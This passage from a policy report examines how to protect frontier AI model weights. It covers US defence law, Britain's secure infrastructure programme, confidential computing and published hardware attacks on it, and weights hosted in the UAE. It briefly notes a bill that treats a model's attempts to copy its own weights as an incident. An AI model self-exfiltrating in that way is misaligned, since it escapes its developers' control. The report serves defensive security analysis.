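The section could also protect the developer's original copy. It applies to any company that develops, stores or hosts a covered system under an agreement with the Pentagon, and it covers the parts involved in both developing and running the system. The Pentagon could therefore make securing the weights on OpenAI's own servers a condition of a contract. But Congress also told the Pentagon to tailor the rules narrowly and to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development, so the final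 requirements may be much weaker than the law allows.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a Pentagon-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy must address tampering, data leakage, attacks through suppliers and "model extraction" (copying a model through its answers). Section 1533 sets up a team to assess AI models, including their security. The law also directs the intelligence agencies to evaluate the use of commercial AI in classified environments, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

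| Requirement | Responsible department | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for adding outside datasets to the Genesis platform, with security measures | Energy | 24 March 2026 |
| First demonstration of the Genesis platform, if funding allows | Energy | 21 August 2026 |
| AI cybersecurity policy (Section 1512) | Defense | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on current AI security and its gaps (Section 1512) | Defense | 31 August 2026 |
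| Framework that covers model weights (Section 1513) | Defense | None, but a progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| Framework for assessing AI models, with security requirements (Section 1533) | Defense | June 2027 |

The framework on weights has no deadline, which is a serious gap because contractors have no new duties until the Pentagon writes them into its purchasing rules. Lawfare warns that the Section 1533 assessments may focus less on safety than the law suggests. It is more optimistic about cybersecurity, where it thinks Congress and the Pentagon broadly agree.

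None of these sections applies directly to OpenAI's copy on Venado, which belongs to a Department of Energy programme. Other rules for classified systems protect that machine, but they were not written for model weights. A company could therefore face different requirements for models it supplies to the Pentagon and to Los Alamos. The Department of Energy could avoid this by adopting the Pentagon's framework for sensitive models on the Genesis platform.

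### Evidence that the rules work

Most of the public evidence concerns requirements, and very little concerns results. Section 1512 requires a report to the armed services committees but not its publication, so outsiders may never learn what the review found. The Genesis order requires a yearly report to the president, the first by 24 November 2026. Its required topics include the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships and scientific results, but not security incidents or tests. The department could add these without a new order.

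The most worrying evidence about the security of the government's classified systems comes from Anthropic's AI model Mythos. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026). Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", attributing the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency.

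Warner's account is second-hand, and the official described finding weaknesses rather than breaking in. Neither named the systems, so there is no particular reason to think that Venado was among them. The testers may also have given Mythos access that a foreign attacker would first have to obtain. Even so, the test suggests that a classified network can be weak on the inside, and that an insider or an infected update might get much further than the network's designers expected. The government can fix the flaws that Mythos found, but it should repeat such tests on any network that holds valuable weights.

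The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, could produce better evidence about losses. It lists theft of model weights first among the "covered incidents" for Pentagon AI. The definition includes attempts by a model to copy its own weights, and credible evidence of an attempted theft or a serious vulnerability. Counting attempts is useful because successful thefts may be rare and hard to detect. If the Department of Energy used the same definition at all 17 laboratories, it could compare how often people tried to reach weights on isolated machines and on the federated platform.

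## The British programme for secure AI infrastructure

Britain wants companies to train and run advanced AI on British machines, so it has to persuade them that their weights will be safe on hardware they don't control. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026) announced a research programme on protecting weights and other sensitive assets. Three bodies run it together: the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

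The programme's documents are direct evidence of what it plans. Researchers have attacked some of the hardware it may rely on, but they extracted test data and keys, not a leading model's weights. Any judgement about how well this hardware would protect weights is therefore an inference.

### The call for information

The government asked companies and researchers how they assess the risks to weights and which technologies could reduce them. It wanted to know how mature each technology was, what it would cost, and whether operators could add it to existing data centres or would have to build it in from the start. It also asked who would pay for better security. Respondents had until 28 February to send up to five pages, and the government listed eight areas that it might research:

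- gateways between systems of different trust, usually called cross-domain solutions
- secure boot, machine identity and attestation
- controls on copying weights, similar to those on films and games
- confidential computing
- advanced cryptography
- monitoring of the fast links between chips, servers and storage
- monitoring of whole AI systems, to help staff notice and investigate break-ins
- defences against people who copy a model, or learn about it, through its answers

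The government planned to use the responses to choose its research priorities and design pilots, including tests in a controlled environment. It said it might publish a short summary without naming respondents. On 20 May the government's page for the call still showed no updates, and no summary, pilot or separate budget appears to have become public since. The NCSC does much of its work out of public view, so pilots may be under way.

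In October 2026 the government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not mention the infrastructure programme. That month, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described wider plans, including changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

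Several organisations published their responses to the call, including CrowdStrike (2026), a security company. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) comes from a company that arranges for hackers to look for flaws in its clients' systems, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Response to Call for Information* (2026) comes from an industry group that promotes confidential computing. These respondents know the technology well, but they would also benefit if the government bought more of it, so independent pilots would be much more informative than their responses.

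### Gateways between systems of different trust

The Australian government's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) explains that a cross-domain gateway connects networks with different security policies and levels of trust. An ordinary firewall mainly decides which connections to allow, whereas a typical cross-domain gateway ends the connection, extracts the content and converts it into a very simple format. A separate component, sometimes built from specialised hardware, then checks that the result follows fixed rules before the gateway passes it on.

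Suppose a laboratory wants to load a new model onto an isolated machine. Some older file formats for weights can contain programs that run when someone opens the file. A gateway could accept only lists of numbers with the expected dimensions and the developer's digital signature, so any hidden program would not get through. It could also let only plain text out of the machine.

Gateways are good at stopping malicious files, attacks on network software and copying through unapproved channels. They cannot detect data hidden in a model's answers, so a programme still needs egress limits. They also cannot detect weights corrupted during training, because those weights are still valid numbers.

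The gateway's main drawbacks are delay and inflexibility, since each new type of file needs its own rules. A gateway that handles one gigabit per second is fast enough for deliveries, as it could pass a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. It would be far too slow between the chips of a training cluster, so it has to sit at the cluster's edge.

Gateways are probably the programme's most mature technology. Defence and intelligence agencies have long used them, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The NCSC developed 13 principles for gateways through pilots with public and private bodies and tests by commercial laboratories, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) covers further guidance that the NCSC issued in spring 2026. techUK's *Cross domain*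 (2026) announces the NCSC's plan for an October briefing on wider use in industry. The research programme aims to turn gateways into standard products that can keep up with AI.

A gateway protects weights only if its operator is trustworthy, because a dishonest host could switch it off or run a cable around it and steal the weights. Gateways therefore suit a programme whose sites trust one another's managers but want to stop an intruder at one site from reaching the rest.

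### Secure boot and attestation

Secure boot prevents a machine from starting with altered software. The chip contains a key, or a fingerprint of one, that nobody can change. When the machine is switched on, the chip uses it to check the signature on the first program. That program checks the next, and so on until the operating system is running.

Attestation lets someone elsewhere verify what started. As each program loads, a security chip adds its fingerprint to a running record:

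rₙ = H(rₙ₋₁ ‖ H(pₙ))

Here pₙ is the program, H is a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two values. Each value of r depends on every earlier one, so removing or reordering a program changes the final result. The chip signs that result with a random number that the developer has just sent, so the machine cannot reuse an old report. The developer then compares the result with the value that approved software should produce.

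These checks can reveal secretly modified firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and prevent a thief with a stolen password from using an unapproved machine, but they can't reveal an unknown flaw in approved software. Attestation would not have prevented the NEAR AI breach, for example, because the attacker exploited the program the server was supposed to run.

The checks take little computing power but can require a lot of administrative work. Every update changes the expected values, and a site that doesn't add the new ones to its list will lock out its own machines. The kind of report also varies by manufacturer. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others, calls for a common format that covers both processors and AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic.

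Ordinary computers already use secure boot, but attestation for an entire AI cluster is still a research problem. The goal of the British programme is attestation that covers hardware, firmware, software, weights and the components of AI agents.

Attestation also has flaws. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes bugs in the standard code for a common security chip that could let an attacker with high privileges falsify attestation reports. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a more basic problem. A report can show that a machine runs the right software without showing that the client is connected to that machine. An attacker could therefore let a client check a genuine server and then divert its data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC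 Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

### Releasing weights only to approved machines

A developer can combine attestation with encryption so that a host stores a model but cannot open it without permission. A typical arrangement has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the file to the host and keeps the key.
2. The host's server creates its own pair of keys in protected memory and includes the public one in its attestation report.
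3. The developer's key service checks the report against a list of approved configurations.
4. The service encrypts the weights' key with the server's public key, so that only this server can read it.
5. The server decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts the model.

This makes stolen disks, backups and intercepted deliveries useless without the key. If ten sites store the encrypted file but only two may receive the key, the weights are usable at just those two. A fragmented programme could therefore keep backups in many places with much less added risk. The server can also check the weights' fingerprint before it starts, so it won't run altered weights.

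The developer can stop issuing keys when an agreement ends. But a server that already has the key may keep working until it restarts, and a dishonest host that found a way to copy the decrypted weights would keep them. Film studios have had a similar problem with encrypted discs. Every player has to be able to decrypt them, so someone who extracts the key from a player can copy the film.

Every site also depends on the key service. If it fails, servers may be unable to restart, and an intruder who controls it could unlock every copy. An isolated laboratory can't contact a developer's service, so it would need a key device on its own premises. Companies already protect passwords and other small secrets this way, but Gekker and colleagues list large-scale key management among the barriers to using this method for AI.

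This kind of encryption makes it reasonably safe to store weights on someone else's machine. But the server has to decrypt them to run the model, and their safety then depends on confidential computing.

### Confidential computing

In a paper written with Anthropic, Irregular describes three parties: the model's owner, who wants to hide the weights; the user, who wants to hide the questions; and the cloud provider, which wants to show that it can see neither. Confidential computing runs the work in a protected environment, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's administrators cannot read. Some AI accelerators have a similar mode, and data can travel encrypted between them and the processor.

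Confidential computing can keep out a curious administrator, another customer on the same server, or a remote intruder who has taken over the host's operating system. Google's *Intel TDX 1.5 full report*, a security review of Intel's version, points out that the technique does not prevent a host from switching the machine off. It also does not stop a user from copying the model through its answers.

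Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working on confidential computing for AI in Microsoft's cloud, as are Amazon and Anthropic in Amazon's, but they describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use. Most work so far covers running models rather than training them, though the weights are just as valuable during training. They also call for proper measurements of how much the protection slows a model, so a government can't yet rely on a general figure for the slowdown. Faults also take more staff time to fix, because engineers can't easily look inside a protected server.

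Gekker and colleagues write that a developer could run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own, including a customer's own servers, and still control the weights. If this worked reliably, a programme could use many operators without having to trust each of them, but recent attacks show that it works only with some operators.

### Attacks on the hardware

Since October 2025, researchers have published a series of attacks on confidential computing in Intel and AMD processors:

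| Attack | Made public | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Control of the operating system and brief physical access | Secrets from Intel and AMD systems, and false attestation for Nvidia accelerators | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are out of scope |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | Access to protected memory and forged attestation on AMD | Fixes issued in late 2025 |
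| TDXRay | April 2026 | Control of the host | Clues to private data on Intel, from how programs use memory | Software inside the environment can prevent it |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the host's software and brief physical access | Full control of protected Intel systems, with a more limited effect on AMD | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the host | Some secrets, including a disk-encryption key, on AMD | First fix in August, another planned for November |
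| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | Access to protected memory and forged attestation on AMD | First fix in August, another planned for December |

The physical attacks are cheap. The equipment for DDRop costs less than $200, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch can fix the problem. In TEE.fail, an attacker can place a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard in about three minutes (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Before TEE.fail, attacks of this kind worked only on an older type of memory. Nvidia's accelerators are affected because their confidential mode relies on the processor's protected environment as its starting point for trust, according to the researchers quoted in SecurityWeek.

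Software-only attacks are more worrying for a cloud customer because a hostile host could carry them out remotely. Fabricked worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested it on only one processor, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

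A forged attestation report is probably the biggest danger to weights, because if a developer's key service accepts one, it will send the attacker the key to the whole model. By contrast, reading terabytes out of protected memory could take a long time, and much of a running model is in the accelerators rather than the processor.

The manufacturers treat software and physical attacks differently. AMD fixed Fabricked, but AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) instead refers programmers to the company's advice on hiding patterns in how their software uses memory.

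The manufacturers' position on physical attacks has exceptions. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes issued for another physical attack as an extra precaution, and Intel points to an optional mode that adds some protection. Manufacturers can fairly state what their products can't do, but customers may not know about these limits. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that more than a dozen organisations gave assurances that were confusing, misleading or false. It also quotes a security veteran, Moore, who was surprised that the makers put physical access "out of scope when it’s the entire point".

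A developer can therefore put some trust in confidential computing when a reputable cloud company guards the building and keeps its firmware up to date. It should not rely on the technique in a building that a hostile state controls, because that state's technicians could open the servers. Confidential computing lets a programme add operators more safely, but the programme must still trust whoever controls physical access to the servers.

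### Keeping many sites up to date

Fixes help only after operators install them. Researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December, about four months before the attack became public. Operators had less time to prepare for Mior because AMD planned to give server makers the last part of the fix in December, several weeks after publication.

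A divided programme has more chances to miss an update. If each of ten operators has a 90% chance of installing a fix within a month, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If every site holds the same weights, they remain exposed until the last operator installs the fix. elsiejang1 similarly argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the security of models in data centres abroad depends on the least secure chip and building.

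Without managing the sites itself, the developer can give operators a strong reason to install firmware fixes. AMD publishes the minimum firmware version that a patched machine should show in its attestation report, so the key service can refuse any machine that reports an older version. An operator that is slow to update would then lose access to the model. This works only when a fix exists and the version number in the report is genuine.

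Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the host's hardware. With homomorphic encryption, for example, a computer does arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but this has so far been much too slow for large language models. The British call includes such methods only "where applicable", which seems sensible for a programme meant to produce pilots soon.

### Monitoring the links between chips

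In an AI cluster, an Nvidia H100 chip can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours, half in each direction, so a two-terabyte model could cross one chip's links in under five seconds. One chip can also read or write another's memory directly. The operating system handles little of this traffic, so ordinary security software monitors little of it.

The British programme aims to detect intruders who use these links to move through a cluster or copy data out of it. Recording how much data each chip sends, and where, would probably slow the cluster very little. Training tends to repeat the same traffic pattern at every step, so a chip that suddenly started collecting weights from all the others would stand out. An intruder who waited until the system was saving a checkpoint would be harder to notice, because many chips send out their weights then anyway.

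Inspecting the data itself would be much more expensive. It may also conflict with confidential computing, because a monitor outside the protected environment can't read the encrypted traffic. The monitor could count the bytes but couldn't tell whether they were weights.

Monitoring is one of the least mature parts of the programme. The call includes a question about how to improve detection, but no named product or cost. Monitoring is worth having on a shared cluster, where an intruder might enter through another customer's job. It offers a developer little protection from the host, who runs the network equipment and could alter the records. The developer would need its own copy of the records, and would still rely on equipment in someone else's building.

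### A sealed device for weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger solution called the secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device stores a model's weights and performs all of the model's computation inside. It resembles the sealed devices in RAND's SL5 benchmark.

The module would differ from a confidential computing server mainly in being simpler. A confidential server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and could perform only the operations needed to run a model. Its memory would have one area for the weights and another for questions and answers, with fixed connections between them. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Because the module would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove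 mathematically that parts of the design are secure, which is impractical for an ordinary processor.

The hardware security modules that protect cryptographic keys contain fairly simple chips. A module that protects model weights would need a powerful accelerator, with enough power and cooling to run it, inside an enclosure that can withstand attacks by a leading state's laboratory. A leading model also needs far more memory than one chip has, so many modules would probably have to work together without exposing the data that passes between them.

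Gekker and colleagues suggest a performance loss of less than 10%. An operator would need about 11% more hardware to make up for a 10% loss. They don't estimate the cost of designing a special chip, which would probably matter more.

They cite estimates that tamper resistance against leading states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to take several years. If work on tamper resistance began now, it would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. The module could therefore easily miss the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Until it is ready, the first SL5 sites will have to rely on guarded buildings and isolation.

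Expert rankings suggest support for both confidential computing and the module. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible security projects from one to five. Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings to points (100 for a five, 10 for a four, 1 for a three, 0 for a two and −10 for a one) and averaged them. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first with 46.89, confidential computing fourth with 42.73 and the module eighth with 35.54.

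The difference between confidential computing in fourth place and the module in eighth means very little. The published averages and spreads are consistent with confidential computing receiving four fives and seven fours, and the module receiving four fives, six fours, two threes and a two. If those were the ratings, the same number of experts gave each technology the top mark, and without its three lowest ratings the module would have outscored confidential computing. The organisers also recruited participants largely through their professional networks. Some of the people who wrote the agenda had worked on RAND's 2024 report, so the module's place on the list is only partly independent support for RAND's idea.

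Both technologies did badly on cost-effectiveness, which Gekker and colleagues calculated as:

importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Confidential computing scored 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects with published scores. The module scored 0.03, and an online collection of security guidance scored 2.29. The formula gives higher scores to easy work that few others are doing, so a low score does not imply that a technology protects weights poorly. It suggests that a small organisation should probably work on something else, while a government with its own testing laboratories and a long-term budget is better placed to take on the module.

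A working module would allow much more fragmentation than any existing protection does. A developer could put the same model in many buildings without giving their operators a file to copy, and could refuse to load new weights into a module whose attestation failed. An operator could still use the model for a forbidden purpose or train an imitation on its answers, and someone might steal the whole device and run it elsewhere. To limit the risk from theft, the developer could make each module stop working unless it regularly received a signed permission, but a laboratory with an isolated network would then need a secure way to bring the permissions in.

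## Weights held in other countries: US export rules and data centres in the Gulf

The host government ultimately controls physical access to servers in a foreign data centre, and confidential computing cannot fully protect model weights from someone with that access. The United States issued rules to address this risk in January 2025 but abandoned enforcement before companies had to comply. OpenAI and its partners have since begun building one of the largest data centres outside the United States, in Abu Dhabi.

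The text of the American rules is public, so it can be checked directly. Information about Abu Dhabi comes mainly from the companies and unnamed officials. There is no publicly known case of a host government taking a developer's weights, so any estimate of that risk relies on argument.

### What a host government can do

A host government can usually get a court order to search a data centre, and many can act faster by citing national security. The government may also order local staff to cooperate and forbid them to tell their employer. Customs officers can open servers entering the country, and the authorities can cut off the power or the network. A contract between two companies does not override these powers. American and European governments can also compel companies on their territory.

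An open raid would probably gain the host country little if the developer kept the keys to the weights in its own country. The disks would be encrypted, and the decrypted copy in the servers' memory would disappear when the power went off. A secret operation is more dangerous because technicians with months of undisturbed access could try one of the cheap physical attacks on confidential computing, and the developer might never notice. Running the site remotely helps by giving local employees less access that others could exploit, but someone nearby still has to replace failed parts.

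### The 2025 rule on weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, was the first American rule to put model weights under export control. It required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training took at least 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best published one. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export rules.

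The bureau would normally approve licences for 18 allies and refuse them for everyone else. But a company based in the United States or one of those allies could store weights at its own sites in most other countries without a licence if the sites met certain security conditions. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was not among the 18, so OpenAI would have needed a licence to give a copy of a model to an Emirati company, and the bureau was likely to refuse it. OpenAI could probably have kept the model at a site it ran in the UAE without a licence.

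A company using this exception had to:

- keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used
- limit the output of every interface to the weights to what its legitimate purpose required
- have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, and tools to detect tampering
- vet everyone with access to the data centre
- have an accredited outside assessor certify the site's basic security every year

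These conditions resemble parts of RAND's SL3, and the output limits were unusually specific. Any interface that could release the whole model within six months had to be narrow, for example limited to running or fine-tuning the model. For a two-terabyte model, that threshold is about 11 gigabytes a day. It seems to have applied to each interface separately, so ten interfaces each releasing 10 gigabytes a day would have stayed below it, though together they could have released the whole model in 20 days.

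The condition on seizure was the hardest to meet, because good procedures could give staff time to erase the keys but could not force foreign police to leave. The licence requirement might have helped more. If a host government demanded a copy of the weights, the company could have replied that American law forbade it to hand them over, and the dispute would then have been between the two governments.

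The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was also likely to become outdated. If better algorithms kept halving the required computing power every eight months, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about an eighth of that two years later, and the rule would no longer cover an equally capable model. The bureau said it would consider better measures if any emerged.

### A rule that nobody enforces

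On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that officials were told not to enforce any of it, including the control on weights.

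However, the department never formally repealed the rule. It sent a replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by mid-March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, Congress's audit office found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Congress could review. In August 2026, the federal code still contained the security conditions for foreign sites, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*.

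A developer that stores weights abroad therefore faces published conditions that no official currently enforces. Meeting them would still be prudent, because a later administration could start enforcing them with little warning. The developer also has a weaker legal reason to refuse the host government a copy of the weights, because that government's lawyers could point out that Washington isn't enforcing its own rule.

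Older controls on chips still apply. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo need a licence for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). These controls make it harder for a thief to get the hardware to run a stolen model, but do much less to control weights, because a foreign site that already has chips can receive a model over the network.

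### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

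Two weeks later Lutnick let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Between 2009 and 2014, the department had issued three opinions saying that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that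 other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The 2025 rule controlled where weights were stored and placed no new limits on using a model through an interface. The 2026 order mainly governed who could use the models, so it did little to prevent weight theft. It may have temporarily reduced the number of Anthropic employees with access, but it did so by nationality, which is a poor guide to who might steal a model.

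A similar order could have a greater effect on weights stored abroad. The order to Anthropic required a licence for transfers within a foreign country as well as for exports. A company under such an order might need a licence to move a model between two buildings in Abu Dhabi, or to let a local engineer work on it. It could also lawfully serve only very few people from the site.

### Who controls Stargate UAE

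The UAE–US AI Campus is a plan for five gigawatts of data centres in the UAE. Its first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to cost $30 billion. The Emirati company G42 is leading the construction, and OpenAI and Oracle will run the cluster, according to Verdict's *G42 and partners to build 1GW Stargate AI data centre*. Nvidia is supplying the chips, and Cisco is supplying the network security. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reports that G42 is paying for the buildings, and that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

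Under this arrangement, American companies control daily operations, while the host country's most senior security official controls the company that constructs the buildings. The campus also depends on local power stations and transmission lines. At full size, it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

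The campus's first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. In August, Khazna Data Centers, which is building the campus, said it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was on track to hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Those terms reduce the risk that weights or chips will reach China through the UAE, but they do not cover what the UAE itself might do with a model on its territory. The report does not mention who may enter the server rooms, whether American staff must be present, or how OpenAI would respond to an order from an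 Emirati court, though the two governments may have settled these points in terms it does not cover.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI will store its best weights in Abu Dhabi. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. If those models run on the cluster, their weights have to be in its memory. But OpenAI could also use the cluster for less valuable models and handle other requests on servers in the United States.

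Speed is a fairly weak reason to move the weights to Abu Dhabi. The city is about 11,000 kilometres from the US east coast, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip takes at least 0.11 seconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice, though the delay could add up for an AI agent that makes hundreds of requests in a row. Better reasons are extra computing capacity and customers' wish to keep their data in the country. OpenAI could meet much of that demand with models whose theft it could tolerate, and keep the weights of its most dangerous model in the United States.

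### Spreading the campus after Iran's attacks

Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. The next month, Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a potential target. According to The Straits Times, officials now expect to replace most of the single campus with a network of data centres across the country, although the first phase will probably continue at its original site. They are also considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 responded that work was progressing as planned.

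A network of sites is harder to destroy than a single campus, but the weights are easier to steal if every site holds a copy. Suppose each site has a 10% chance per year of being put out of action, independently of the others. The yearly chance of losing the local service is then 10% with the model at one site, 1% with copies at two, and 0.1% with copies at three. The second copy provides most of the benefit, so a programme with ten sites would have little reason to put the model at all of them.

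The need for copies is even smaller than this, because OpenAI would still have the original in the United States. A missile could interrupt the service in Abu Dhabi but could not destroy the model. OpenAI could store encrypted weights at a reserve site and release the key only after an attack.

An attack could also make theft easier, because staff would evacuate and unvetted rescue and repair crews would need to enter. The developer should be able to erase the site's keys from abroad. Underground sites would help against both dangers, since they are harder to bomb and usually have few entrances. Officials are considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains, which would also be a sensible place for valuable weights.

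### The host's own risk

The main danger for the UAE is that its supplier might withdraw the model. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with Abu Dhabi's government, state investment funds and energy companies. If OpenAI or the US government cut off access, many of those organisations could lose the service at once. A data centre in Abu Dhabi would not necessarily prevent this, because the American companies running it have to obey American orders.

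The dependence is mutual. Lee reports that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round worth $20–30 billion. The potential investment gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep the service running, but could also make it harder to refuse if its hosts asked for closer access to the weights.

The June order showed that the risk of losing access is real, because businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares this with satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo partly because the United States could deny it the use of GPS, despite decades of alliance.

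A host country can protect itself by running models that nobody can withdraw. The UAE has developed its own, including Jais and K2 Think, and wants to help other countries develop theirs (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Any state can also keep a copy of an open-weight model, but these models perform worse than the best closed ones. In a British and American test in July 2026, Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards turned off, succeeded in six or seven. An open model is a useful backup, but a government that relied on it alone would give up some of the best tools for finding flaws in its own systems.

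A copy of the closed model would solve the performance problem, but the developer would have to trust the host with its most valuable asset. One compromise is to store an encrypted copy in the host country and give the key to a neutral third party, who would release the key if the developer withdrew service in breach of the contract. This protects the host if there is a commercial dispute or the developer goes bankrupt, but it would probably fail against a government order like the one in June, because the US could forbid the developer to take part or treat the release of the key as an illegal export.

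### Digital embassies

Some governments want legal protection for computers they keep abroad. A digital embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another country's data or systems under special legal guarantees. Estonia keeps backups of important state data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that bars anyone from entering the premises without Estonia's consent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes extending the idea to AI, because most countries cannot build all the infrastructure they need at home.

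An agreement of this kind would suit a small country that trains a model on confidential records but has too little electricity or too few chips. It could rent part of a data centre abroad, and the host country would promise not to search the servers or make staff hand over the weights. The United States could in principle seek the same promise for American models stored in Abu Dhabi.

The promise would protect the weights best against ordinary courts and police, who would have clear instructions to stay out. A host that openly broke it would damage its reputation with every other customer. It would protect them much less against the host's intelligence service, which could copy the weights in secret and deny it. Governments still search their own embassies for hidden microphones, even though embassies have legal protection. A guest government would likewise need its own guards, its own technicians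 and regular inspections of the hardware.

A government that runs a closed foreign model in a data centre in a third country depends on both the host government and the developer's government. If a European ministry ran a closed American model in a digital embassy in the UAE, its own country's law might protect its data, but the UAE would control the power supply and the US government could order the developer to end the service. The ministry would need commitments from both governments, and a reserve model it could run at home if either broke its commitment.

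## One national project or several: the security argument

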